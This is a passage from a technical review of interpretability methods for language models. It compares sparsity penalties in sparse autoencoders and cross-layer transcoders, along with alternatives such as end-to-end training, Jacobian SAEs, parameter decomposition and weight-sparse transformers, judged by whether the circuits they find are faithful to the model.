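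Setting $e$ to 0 inside the network would still distinguish the two mechanisms. Whether this matters depends partly on how the circuit will be used. A shortcut that gives the right answers may be enough for forecasting answers to new prompts. But someone who wants to change the model, for example by removing an intermediate feature, needs to know what the later layers will do without it, and a circuit that skips the intermediate step predicts this incorrectly.

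## Experiments with changed sparsity penalties

Since 2024, researchers have replaced the L1 penalty several times, mostly to get better reconstruction from the same number of active latents. They have rarely checked whether the new dictionaries follow the model's steps more closely. The changes either correct the size of activations or, in newer proposals for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), target skipped steps.

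### Removing shrinkage

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), observed that an SAE's encoder both decides which latents are active and estimates how strong they are. The L1 penalty is needed for the first and distorts the second. A Gated SAE therefore computes the two separately. Leaving out a centring term, its latents are

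$$f(x) = \mathbb{1}[\pi(x) > 0] \odot \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{mag}}\,x + b_{\text{mag}}), \qquad \pi(x) = W_{\text{gate}}\,x + b_{\text{gate}}.$$

The gate $\pi$ switches each latent on or off, and the L1 penalty applies only to the gate. The switch has no useful gradient, so an extra loss term trains the positive gate values to reconstruct the input by themselves.

The method corrects the sizes of active latents but still uses L1 to select them. Suppose a single latent should have the value $a$ and the penalty weight is $\lambda$. The gate value settles at $a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that is negative, as the latent would in an ordinary L1 dictionary. When the gate value is positive, the output is $a$. With $\lambda = 1$, a latent that should be 5 has a gate value of 4.5 and an output of 5, while a latent that should be 0.4 has a gate value of zero and stays off.

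On models with up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as L1 SAEs to reach similar accuracy, and their reconstructions had the right average length. Human raters found the two kinds of latent about equally interpretable. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also report that rescaling the latents of a trained L1 SAE did not make it match a Gated SAE, which suggests that the L1 penalty had affected the latents' directions as well as the sizes of their activations.

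JumpReLU SAEs replace L1 with a penalty on L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed that the slope of the average loss with respect to a latent's threshold is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid \pi_i = \theta_i] - \lambda\big)\, p_i(\theta_i).$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the latent's value before the threshold, $p_i(\theta_i)$ is how often that value falls near the threshold, and $I_i$ is the error the latent removes there. Training raises the threshold if the latent removes less than $\lambda$ of error when its value is near the threshold, and lowers it if the latent removes more. A latent of strength $z$ that overlaps with no others removes $z^2$ of error, so the threshold settles at $\sqrt{\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 1$, a latent of strength 5 stays at 5, and any latent weaker than 1 is off.

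The penalty still rewards using fewer latents, because each active latent adds $\lambda$ to it, whatever the latent's strength. Replacing two active latents with one that has the same output therefore lowers the penalty by $\lambda$. Feature absorption, for example, still reduces the penalty.

The L0 penalty acts only on the thresholds, and the other weights train on reconstruction alone, so the penalty still influences the learned directions, but only indirectly. Once the thresholds exclude some features that are present, latents that include parts of those features reduce the reconstruction error, as happened in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic data.

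TopK has no sparsity penalty, so it doesn't shrink the activations of the latents it keeps. But its limit on the number of active latents still favors merging features, because when one latent represents two features together, another can be used for a third.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. They warned that better reconstruction at a given sparsity is not always an improvement, so they added other tests, including probes for 61 known concepts and a check of whether removing one latent affects only a few outputs. When they put the SAE's reconstructions into GPT-4, its predictions fell to about the level of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. These tests measure how useful and accurate the latents are, but they do not compare mechanisms.

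### The tanh penalty

CLTs often use JumpReLU together with the tanh penalty, which approximates L0 because it flattens out for strong latents. For a latent with activation $a$ and a decoder of length 1, the slope of the penalty $\lambda \tanh(ca)$ is

$$\lambda c\,\big(1 - \tanh^2(ca)\big).$$

With $c = 4$ and $\lambda = 1$, the penalty's slope at strength 1 is 0.005, so shrinkage is about 0.003, compared with 0.5 under L1. Near zero the slope is 4, so weak latents get a gradient that pushes them toward zero. An exact count of active latents would not provide this gradient.

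The approximation takes some care to tune because, according to the report on Neuronpedia, $c$, the penalty weight and the learning rate interact, and bad combinations leave many latents dead. Draye and colleagues add a term to their CLT loss that raises the values of latents too far below zero to fire. According to the Neuronpedia report, such terms can make a dictionary look healthier by keeping alive latents that contribute little.

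The same report also suggests a simpler change, using a weaker penalty. For a graph of a given size, the best replacement scores came from training transcoders with about five to ten times as many active latents as the final graph needed, and then pruning. With a weaker penalty, a wrong dictionary also has to be more accurate to get a lower loss than the correct one. But the researchers chose this range by replacement score, which can't detect a skipped step, and in synthetic data, setting L0 too high caused other errors.

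### Charging for each decoder

In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues call for care in choosing sparsity objectives. Their preferred remedy for skipped steps is to change how the penalty combines a latent's decoder lengths. If $a_i$ is the latent's activation and $d_{i,\ell}$ the decoder vector with which it writes to layer $\ell$, the usual penalty of Ameisen and colleagues and the proposed one are

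$$\lambda \sum_i \tanh\Big(c\,a_i \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_\ell \lVert d_{i,\ell} \rVert^2}\Big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda \sum_i \tanh\Big(c\,a_i \textstyle\sum_\ell \lVert d_{i,\ell} \rVert\Big).$$

Lange and colleagues expect $N$ decoders to cost about $N$ times as much as one under the second version, instead of $\sqrt{N}$ times. That would be true if the penalty were linear, but for a strongly active latent the tanh is already nearly flat, so a larger number inside it changes almost nothing. To charge fully for every layer, the penalty would need a separate tanh for each decoder:

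$$\lambda \sum_i \sum_\ell \tanh\big(c\,a_i \lVert d_{i,\ell} \rVert\big).$$

The following costs are for decoders of length 1, with $c = 4$ and $\lambda = 1$:

| Penalty | One latent writing to four layers, strength 1 | The same, strength 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| tanh of the joined length | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| tanh of the summed lengths | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Separate tanh for each layer | 4.00 | 0.79 |
| For comparison: four latents writing to one layer each | 4.00 | 0.79 |

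Lange and colleagues had not trained a CLT with summed lengths when they proposed the change. In the one reported trial, which was informal, Jakob Hansen tried summing the lengths while training CLTs for Qwen 3 and saw little change in how the active latents were spread over the layers. The decoder lengths varied more, which made it harder to choose the coefficient inside the tanh. He suggested that a separate loss term on decoder length might help.

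Hansen's description implies that the sum was inside the tanh, where it would hardly affect strongly active latents. His result is therefore weak evidence against penalizing each layer. It also concerns the number of active latents per layer, which is only an indirect sign of skipped steps.

In the Boolean toy network, a penalty with a separate tanh for each layer roughly counts pairs of an active latent and a layer it writes to. The network's own five neurons use 1.25 such pairs on an average input. A lookup table uses 1.00, whether it skips the second step or is followed by the true second step. Skipping the step therefore no longer lowers the penalty, but it does not raise it either, and memorising the inputs still gives a lower penalty than using the true neurons.

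Penalizing a latent in full for each layer it writes to would also remove a legitimate advantage of sharing one latent across layers. If four layers really do build one feature together, a single latent for it would be penalized as much as four, and the main reason left to use one would be that it takes up less of the dictionary. Lange and colleagues suspect that CLTs may face an unavoidable conflict between faithfulness and efficient descriptions of such features.

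Lindsey and colleagues trained crosscoders with an L1 penalty weighted by the summed decoder lengths, without a tanh. Many of the latents still had substantial decoders in most or all of the layers, which shows that penalizing the full summed length does not prevent decoders from spanning many layers. It does not show that those decoders are wrong, because the crosscoders reconstructed the residual stream, where a feature can persist through many layers after the model has computed it.

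### Limiting how far a latent can write

A more direct restriction is to let each latent write only to nearby layers, such as the next five. In a model with 80 layers, a full CLT needs 3,240 sets of decoders, one for every permitted pair of layers, while a five-layer limit needs about 400. Lange and colleagues think this would prevent many of the worst errors, because the errors they saw often involved latents writing to distant layers.

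However, a shorter range does not prevent short skips. The toy CLT skipped a step by writing to the next layer, so any limit that allowed writes to the next layer would also allow this error. Only a per-layer transcoder (PLT) rules it out. A CLT could also chain several short skips together.

Lindsey and colleagues had tried a similar limit on crosscoders in 2024 to save computation. They varied the window from one layer, equivalent to a separate SAE per layer, to the whole model. The loss improved almost linearly with window size, so no size gave most of the benefit for little compute. A crosscoder with a limited window performed about as well as a smaller unrestricted one trained with the same compute. Lindsey and colleagues did not measure whether a shorter window made circuits more faithful, and no published trial appears to have done so for CLTs.

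### Penalising uneven activity and rewarding neuron-like latents

Two other proposals from Lange and colleagues are untested. One would penalise large differences in L0 between layers, to stop early latents from taking over most of the computation. They note that this could force latents to fire in layers that do little computation. It also would not guarantee that late latents represent the right steps. In the toy network, a second-layer latent could keep the penalty low by firing and adding a negligible amount, while a first-layer latent still wrote the answer.

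The other proposal would reward latents whose activations follow those of real neurons in each layer. This would help in the second-layer case, since the only neuron there computes the skipped step. Shabalin and Piotrowski provide some support for the idea in language models. They found that neuron features account for almost all of a transcoder's Jacobian alignment in late layers. They also found that sparse neurons came close to the best match they estimated any transcoder could reach.

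A transcoder could copy neurons that each respond to several unrelated concepts, although it is supposed to separate those concepts. In the closest existing experiment, Shabalin and Piotrowski started latents near neurons without changing the objective, which improved the Jacobian match only slightly. A related method, Jacobian matching, rewards the right response without requiring latents to copy individual neurons. Olah tried it in a one-layer network.

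### One limit for all layers

Cross-Layer TopK, which Zhuo and colleagues published in November 2026, is the largest recent experiment with a changed sparsity rule. They designed it to improve reconstruction rather than to prevent skipped steps. Middle layers are harder to reconstruct than others, so a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that must use the same number of latents in every layer wastes some latents on the easier ones.

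This is the version of TopK with a shared limit, described earlier for the toy network's skipped step. For each token, it keeps the $K$ latents with the highest scores in the whole CLT, where the score is

$$s_i = a_i \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_\ell \lVert d_{i,\ell} \rVert^2},$$

and $a_i$ is the latent's value before selection. Zhuo and colleagues' CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base had 32,768 latents per layer and $K = 360$. They began with 3,600 active latents and lowered the number over the first quarter of training. Unexplained variance in the table is the average over layers:

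| Sparsity rule | Active latents | Unexplained variance | Dead latents | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK in each layer | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| BatchTopK across layers | 289 | 29.04% | Not reported | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

BatchTopK did slightly better than Cross-Layer TopK during training, at 26.98%, but lost this advantage afterward. Zhuo and colleagues estimated each latent's final threshold from batches in which the latent had fired. These were the batches where it was most active, so the thresholds were too high and too few latents fired.

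The gap between JumpReLU and Cross-Layer TopK is large, but it probably says as much about training as about the two rules. JumpReLU used a penalty from McDougall and colleagues,

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\,\big(L_0 - L_0^\star\big)^2,$$

where $L_0^\star$ is the target, here 360. The pressure fades as $L_0$ nears the target, and training stalled at 452. Dead latents explain only part of the remaining gap. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the dictionary lowers unexplained variance by about 11% and doubling the number of active latents lowers it by about 9%. By those rates, a Cross-Layer TopK dictionary with as few living latents as the JumpReLU one, and 452 of them active, would leave about 28.6% unexplained.

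In the Neuronpedia report's trials on GPT-2, JumpReLU gave the best CLTs but needed more tuning. Those CLTs used the tanh penalty, so Zhuo and colleagues' comparison does not cover the most common way to train a JumpReLU CLT.

The comparison with TopK in each layer is cleaner because only the selection rule differs. Cross-Layer TopK used fewer latents in the last layers and more in the middle ones, with between 0.90 and 14.36 active per layer. With JumpReLU, the number of active latents peaked in the same layer but varied far more across layers, from 1.35 to 28.49.

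Reconstruction improved in the first 27 of the 36 layers and got worse in the last nine, by up to 2.2 percentage points. The last layers' reliance on earlier latents is consistent with the CLT skipping late steps, but also with the late layers adding to features that earlier layers had begun.

The circuit scores suggest that sharing the limit did not shorten the circuits much. The simple formula from the previous section estimates the replacement score by raising the completeness score to the power of the path length. Applied to the scores in the table, it gives paths of about 4.7 links for Cross-Layer TopK and 4.9 for TopK in each layer. With paths of 4.9 links, the better completeness score alone would raise the replacement score from 0.577 to about 0.60, which is more than half of the improvement. The calculation is rough, and both CLTs could have skipped steps to a similar extent.

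The score that selects latents still uses the joined decoder length. This makes sense for reconstruction, because leaving out a latent raises the total squared error by $s_i^2$ if its outputs overlap with no others and the reconstruction is otherwise exact. But the score favours latents in early layers. If each layer's decoder vector has length 1, a first-layer latent that writes to all 36 layers has a joined length of 6, so it needs only a sixth of the activation of a last-layer latent to get the same score.

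Summing the lengths would make this worse, because a longer decoder here makes a latent more likely to be selected instead of increasing its penalty, and the first-layer latent's length would count as 36 instead of 6. An equivalent of Lange and colleagues' proposal would have to count every layer that a latent writes to against the limit of 360. Zhuo and colleagues did not try this, and they did not test any of their CLTs on a network with a known mechanism or by changing the original model's intermediate values.

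## Alternatives to penalising active features

Every objective in the previous section still favours a dictionary that uses few latents. Other researchers have changed what the objective measures by training dictionaries on the model's output, penalising links between latents, decomposing the weights instead of the activations, or looking for sparsity in the model itself.

### Training on the model's output

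An ordinary SAE has to reproduce large activity even if the model makes no use of it. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on the model's predictions instead. They inserted the SAE's output into GPT-2 small, ran the remaining layers with their weights fixed, and minimised

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\,\lVert f(x) \rVert_1,$$

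where $y$ and $\hat{y}$ are the next-token probabilities without and with the SAE. The L1 penalty is still there, but the reconstruction error is gone. The table compares three SAEs at layer 6 that damage the model's predictions by a similar amount:

| Training objective | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
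| Output only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Training SAEs end-to-end, on the model's output, cut the number of active latents by more than half. But activations at every later layer were much further from the original model's than with an ordinary SAE, so the model was reaching similar predictions through different intermediate computations. Two end-to-end SAEs trained from different random initialisations also learned quite different latents, while two ordinary SAEs learned similar ones.

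In the Boolean toy network, the second layer computes $i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, so its output depends only on the sum of the four intermediate values. An SAE between the layers with one latent per neuron has an average L0 of 1. A different SAE could have a single latent that fires only when both XORs hold and sets $e = 2$. The second layer then computes $\text{ReLU}(2-1) = 1$ on those inputs and 0 on all others, which is always correct, and the average L0 is 0.25. But the original network never sets $e$ to 2, and it computes the AND in the second layer, not before it as this SAE does. This SAE still scores better than the first on an objective that measures only the output and sparsity.

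Braun and colleagues foresaw the problem and added a term for the squared error at each later layer:

$$\frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $l$ is the SAE's layer, $L$ is the number of layers, and $a^{(k)}$ and $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ are the activity at layer $k$ without and with the SAE. In the toy network, the false value of $e$ would remain in the residual stream after the second layer, so the extra term would penalise it. In GPT-2, the term brought errors in the later layers close to those of an ordinary SAE and made the latents similar across random starts, but slightly more latents were active than with training on the output alone. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training.

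### Preserving what a probe can read

Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the reconstruction error and adds a term for information that linear probes can recover. ("Decoder" here means such a probe, not the decoder of the SAE.) Let $X$ hold the activity on $n$ inputs, one input per row. For any set of target values $y$, the best regularised linear probe on $X$ predicts $K_X\,y$, where

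$$K_X = X(X^\top X + n\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top .$$

If $\hat{X}$ is the SAE's reconstruction and $Y$ holds random targets, the loss is

$$\alpha\,\frac{\lVert X - \hat{X}\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2} + \gamma\,\frac{\lVert (K_X - K_{\hat{X}})\,Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert K_X Y\rVert_F^2},$$

together with a BatchTopK limit on active latents.

The new term gives weak directions more weight than squared error does. Deshpande derives its form for a simpler problem, in which the reconstruction can keep only a limited number of directions and has no sparsity constraint. In that problem, leaving out a direction with total squared activity $\sigma^2$ adds $\sigma^2$ to the squared error but $\big(\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+n\lambda)\big)^2$ to the probe error. If one direction has $\sigma^2 = 100\,n\lambda$ and another has $\sigma^2 = n\lambda$, leaving out the first adds 100 times as much squared error as leaving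 out the second, but only about four times as much probe error (0.98 against 0.25).

On GPT-2 small, with 16,384 latents and about 32 active per token, the method reduced the probe error by 10.6% to 11.4% in three pairs of training runs and slightly improved reconstruction. The model's predictions on ordinary text were also slightly closer to the original. But on a task where the model must work out which of two named people a sentence refers to, accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower than with an ordinary SAE. Probes limited to five latents also did slightly worse in the one pair of SAEs that Deshpande tested this way.

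Unlike a probe, the model's later layers cannot adapt to the reconstruction. If an SAE rotated every activation vector in the same way, the probe error would be zero even though those layers would receive nonsense. The reconstruction term rules out this case, but a probe can still read information the model never uses. Because the targets are random, the new term provides no evidence about which information that is, whereas output training does.

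### Penalising links between latents

Jacobian SAEs address computation more directly. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train one TopK SAE on the input of an MLP and another on its output. The function from the first set of latents to the second decodes the input latents, runs the model's own MLP and encodes the result. If $J$ is the Jacobian of this function, the loss is

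$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lVert y - \hat{y}\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}| ,$$

with both errors averaged over coordinates. The penalty favours a circuit with few strong links between input and output latents. Unlike Olah's Jacobian matching, which trains a substitute for the MLP, this method changes only the latents that describe the MLP's input and output.

With 32,000 latents in each SAE, the Jacobian has about a billion entries per token, but at most 1,024 of them can be nonzero when $k = 32$, which keeps the computation manageable. Training a pair on Pythia-70M took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE.

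On Pythia-410M, a moderate penalty removed most of the large entries with little loss of reconstruction quality, and the latents were about as interpretable as before. Farnik and colleagues repeated the experiment after randomising the model's weights. Even with ordinary SAEs, the trained model had substantially fewer large entries than the random one, and the penalty reduced them by a larger proportion in the trained model. This test distinguishes trained from random models better than interpretability scores, which had failed to do so in many settings. The result suggests that sparse links reflect something the model learned, but it doesn't confirm any particular link.

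A derivative describes only small changes, so Farnik and colleagues tested whether it also predicts larger ones by lowering input latents by 1 (a typical active latent had a value of 2.5). For 97.7% of input-output pairs, the derivative almost exactly predicted how much the output latent changed. However, each test changed one latent and held the others fixed. A link can be linear on every input and still have a different slope on each, so it may not hold from one sentence to the next, as Dunefsky and colleagues worried.

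The penalty can also favour a wrong set of latents. Suppose an output feature is the sum of three input features with perpendicular directions. Separate latents have three links of strength 1, for a penalty of 3. If the features usually occur together, one merged latent along their diagonal has a single link of strength $\sqrt{3}$, for a penalty of about 1.73. An L1 penalty on activations gives the same saving for this merger. Farnik and colleagues note that a sparse circuit implies a sparse Jacobian, but not the reverse.

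### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for mechanisms in the model's weights. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents,

$$W^l \approx \sum_c U_c^l\,(V_c^l)^\top ,$$

each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. For every input, small auxiliary networks predict each subcomponent's causal importance $g_c^l$, a number between 0 and 1. Training multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask between $g_c^l$ and 1. An unimportant one can therefore be off, fully on or anything in between, while one with an importance of 1 always stays on. The loss, leaving out a version of the second term that masks one layer at a time, is

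$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_l \Big\lVert W^l - \sum_c U_c^l (V_c^l)^\top \Big\rVert_F^2 + \beta_1\, D\big(f(x|W'),\, f(x|W)\big) + \beta_3 \sum_{l,c} |g_c^l|^p ,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $W'$ contains the masked weights and $D$ measures the difference in output. The first term makes the subcomponents add up to the model, the second makes the unimportant ones removable, and the third keeps the important ones few.

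The first term limits the method's ability to produce mechanisms that the model doesn't have. Suppose a model has one mechanism for dogs. A transcoder can split it into a latent for terriers and a latent for hounds, both at full strength, because only one of them fires at a time. The first term discourages splitting the weights this way, because two full-strength copies would add up to twice the model's weights. Two half-strength copies would add up correctly, but both would have to be active for every dog, which raises the total importance from 1 to 2. The first term also makes it harder to skip a step. No first-layer weight in the Boolean toy network writes to $i$, so a subcomponent that did so would need others to cancel it.

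Stochastic parameter decomposition recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy models that Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tried. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied it to a two-layer transformer that must find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy the token that followed it. The expected circuit has two attention steps, and the decomposition found both. Five of the six matrices used a single subcomponent each, and the sixth used 11, apparently because one direction cannot represent the identity of 128 different tokens.

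Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small on just two sentences, about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. The decomposition had 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing the directions specific to one athlete in the original model lowered the probability of that athlete's sport and had little effect on the other sentence. But they warn that when the data use so little of the model, training can write new computation into the unused subcomponents. To discourage this, they replaced only a random subset of the layers at a time, so that the decomposition could not rely on its subcomponents being present in every layer.

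### Random and adversarial ablation

The third term of the loss still favours some decompositions over others. If a model runs two mechanisms and either alone is enough for the right answer, the decomposition with the lowest loss marks one of them as unimportant. A circuit drawn from the important subcomponents would then omit a mechanism that the model runs.

Cancellation is a more serious problem. Suppose the model produces an output of 1 through 100 subcomponents that contribute 0.01 each. A decomposition could add a shortcut that contributes 1 and another 100 subcomponents that contribute $-0.01$ each. The total is unchanged, but only the shortcut needs to count as important. With independent random masks on the other 200 subcomponents, the output averages 1 and typically varies by about 0.04, so random masking would barely reveal the problem. Deliberately turning off the model's own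 subcomponents and turning on the cancelling ones would give an output of 0.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added masks that an optimiser chooses to do as much damage as possible. They decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, and an average of 205 were important at each position. The original model's loss was 2.71. It rose to 2.84 with random masks and to 2.94 with only the important subcomponents switched on.

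The adversarial results were weaker. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160. By 160 steps, the model was doing worse than if it gave every token equal probability. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, because an unrestricted adversary could exploit random noise to break even a faithful circuit. Nobody has established how much robustness a faithful circuit should have.

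They also compared their decomposition with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model, replacing all four MLPs at once. The decomposition lost less accuracy at the same sparsity, whether they counted active units or active parameters. But it had the advantage of training on the model's output, and its lead disappeared when the transcoders trained on matching objectives. Those transcoders did well mainly under the conditions they had trained for, while the decomposition held up better when conditions changed.

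### Circuits made of neurons

The simplest way to avoid bias from a trained dictionary is to analyse the model's neurons directly. Arora and colleagues trace circuits in the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, ranking the neurons by their estimated effect on the output. The neuron baseline in Ameisen and colleagues' comparison instead selected neurons by how active they were.

To test a circuit, they fix every neuron outside it at its average value and check whether the model still prefers the right answer. On sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb has to agree with the first noun, circuits of about 200 neurons preserved the preference almost completely. Circuits made from the MLP's output coordinates instead of its neurons had to be about 100 times larger.

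The method needs no training and only one backward pass per prompt, but its circuits are hard to read. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it selected 257 neurons, from which Arora and colleagues picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. In the agreement task, keeping just over 80% of the effect required about 100,000 links.

A circuit can also pass this test for the wrong reason. Fixing thousands of neurons at their averages removes the effects of some that push toward the answer and some that push away from it, and a search can choose which neurons to fix so that these effects cancel. In a comment on *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition suspected that this happens in recent neuron circuits, but said they had not checked.

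### Transformers with sparse weights

One alternative is to make the model itself sparse before trying to explain it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models on Python code with an ordinary prediction loss. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

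For each of 20 simple tasks, they then pruned each model to the smallest circuit that could do the task. At the same accuracy, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. The circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 links. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the string.

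Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so a very long nested list should dilute the signal and cause the model to close the list with only one bracket. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than a small circuit alone, because the researchers predicted the failure from the mechanism before finding it.

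Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the most capable models. To explain an existing model, they train a sparse one alongside it, with translators between the two at every layer. Each translator is in effect an SAE, so the same questions about learned dictionaries apply to it.

Pruning can also produce unfaithful circuits. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori repeated the main experiments on children's stories. He altered a pronoun task so that the "correct" next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had never learned this rule, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The circuit for the real task had about 10 nodes. In other circuits, a node responded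 to male names before pruning and to female names after it.

Drori also pruned a model on sentences with two people of opposite sexes, where the correct pronoun matches the first person. A circuit can get these right by using the first name, or by using the second and predicting the opposite pronoun. Sentences with two people of the same sex distinguish the two rules, and the full model completed 81% of those correctly. Many of the pruned circuits got almost all of them wrong, because they relied on a rule that fitted the pruning data but was not the one the full model used.

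Drori blames the pruning method, not the sparse training. He set the removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used average values, and he thinks averages might have given larger but more faithful circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of whole circuits and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have a clear meaning of their own, unlike the weights of ordinary models.

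### Counting bits instead of latents

L0 penalises every active unit equally, regardless of the dictionary's size or the unit's complexity. Description length instead counts the bits needed to write down the explanation. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey proposed this for SAEs in 2024. According to Deshpande's summary, their method fixes a level of accuracy and selects the SAE with the shortest combined description of its activations and decoder.

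Even the list of active latents gets longer as the dictionary grows. Saying which 32 of $M$ latents are active takes

$$\log_2 \binom{M}{32}$$

bits, or about 330 for a dictionary of 16,384 latents and 522 for one of about a million. L0 is 32 in both cases. Gao and colleagues make a similar point about sparse weights. Specifying which of $N$ weights are nonzero takes roughly $L_0 \log N$ bits, so a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has more freedom.

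Units can also differ in complexity. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im et al., 2025) replaces an MLP with tens of thousands of small expert layers, with only a few active at a time. Across four language models, this preserved predictions better than transcoders did with the same number of active units. But an active expert applies a whole matrix to the MLP's hidden values, whereas an active transcoder latent adds a single vector, so explanations with the same number of active units are not necessarily equally simple.

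Penalising description length should discourage lookup tables, because a large table takes many bits to write down, but whether it does depends on how the activations are encoded. In the version of the toy network that requires ten XORs to hold, a table needs 1,024 latents for the true inputs, while the two-step circuit needs 21 neurons. Naming the active table entry takes 10 bits. In the two-step circuit, exactly one neuron of each XOR's pair is active, so a code that uses this fact also needs 10 bits, and the circuit has the shorter total description because its dictionary is smaller. A code that treats the 20 first-layer neurons as independent coin tosses needs 20 bits. The table then saves 10 bits on every true input, and with enough data this exceeds the bits needed to describe its extra latents.

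### A separate test for each preference

All of these methods still prefer some kind of simplicity, and a test has to target the errors that the particular preference rewards.

| Approach | What it tries to keep small | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end SAE | Latents needed for the right output | Compare the activity at later layers |
| Decoder-preserving SAE | Latents needed for the same probe results | Run the model's own later layers on specific tasks |
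| Jacobian SAE | Links between latents | Change known features one at a time, on many inputs |
| Parameter decomposition | Parts of the weights needed on each input | Search for harmful combinations of masks |
| Neuron or sparse-weight circuit | Units left after pruning | Switch random subsets of the removed units back on, and try new kinds of prompt |
| Description length | Bits in the explanation | Repeat the comparison with a different code |

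Agreement between methods with different biases is also stronger evidence than agreement between two transcoders, which can share the same bias. In the Dallas example, Arora and colleagues sorted their 23 neurons into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. The groups match those Anthropic's researchers had found with a cross-layer transcoder in a different model. Suppressing the Texas neurons made Llama name the capitals of other states, so the intermediate step is unlikely to be an artifact of the transcoder's sparsity penalty. The agreement would be more convincing if Arora and colleagues had grouped the neurons without knowing the earlier result.
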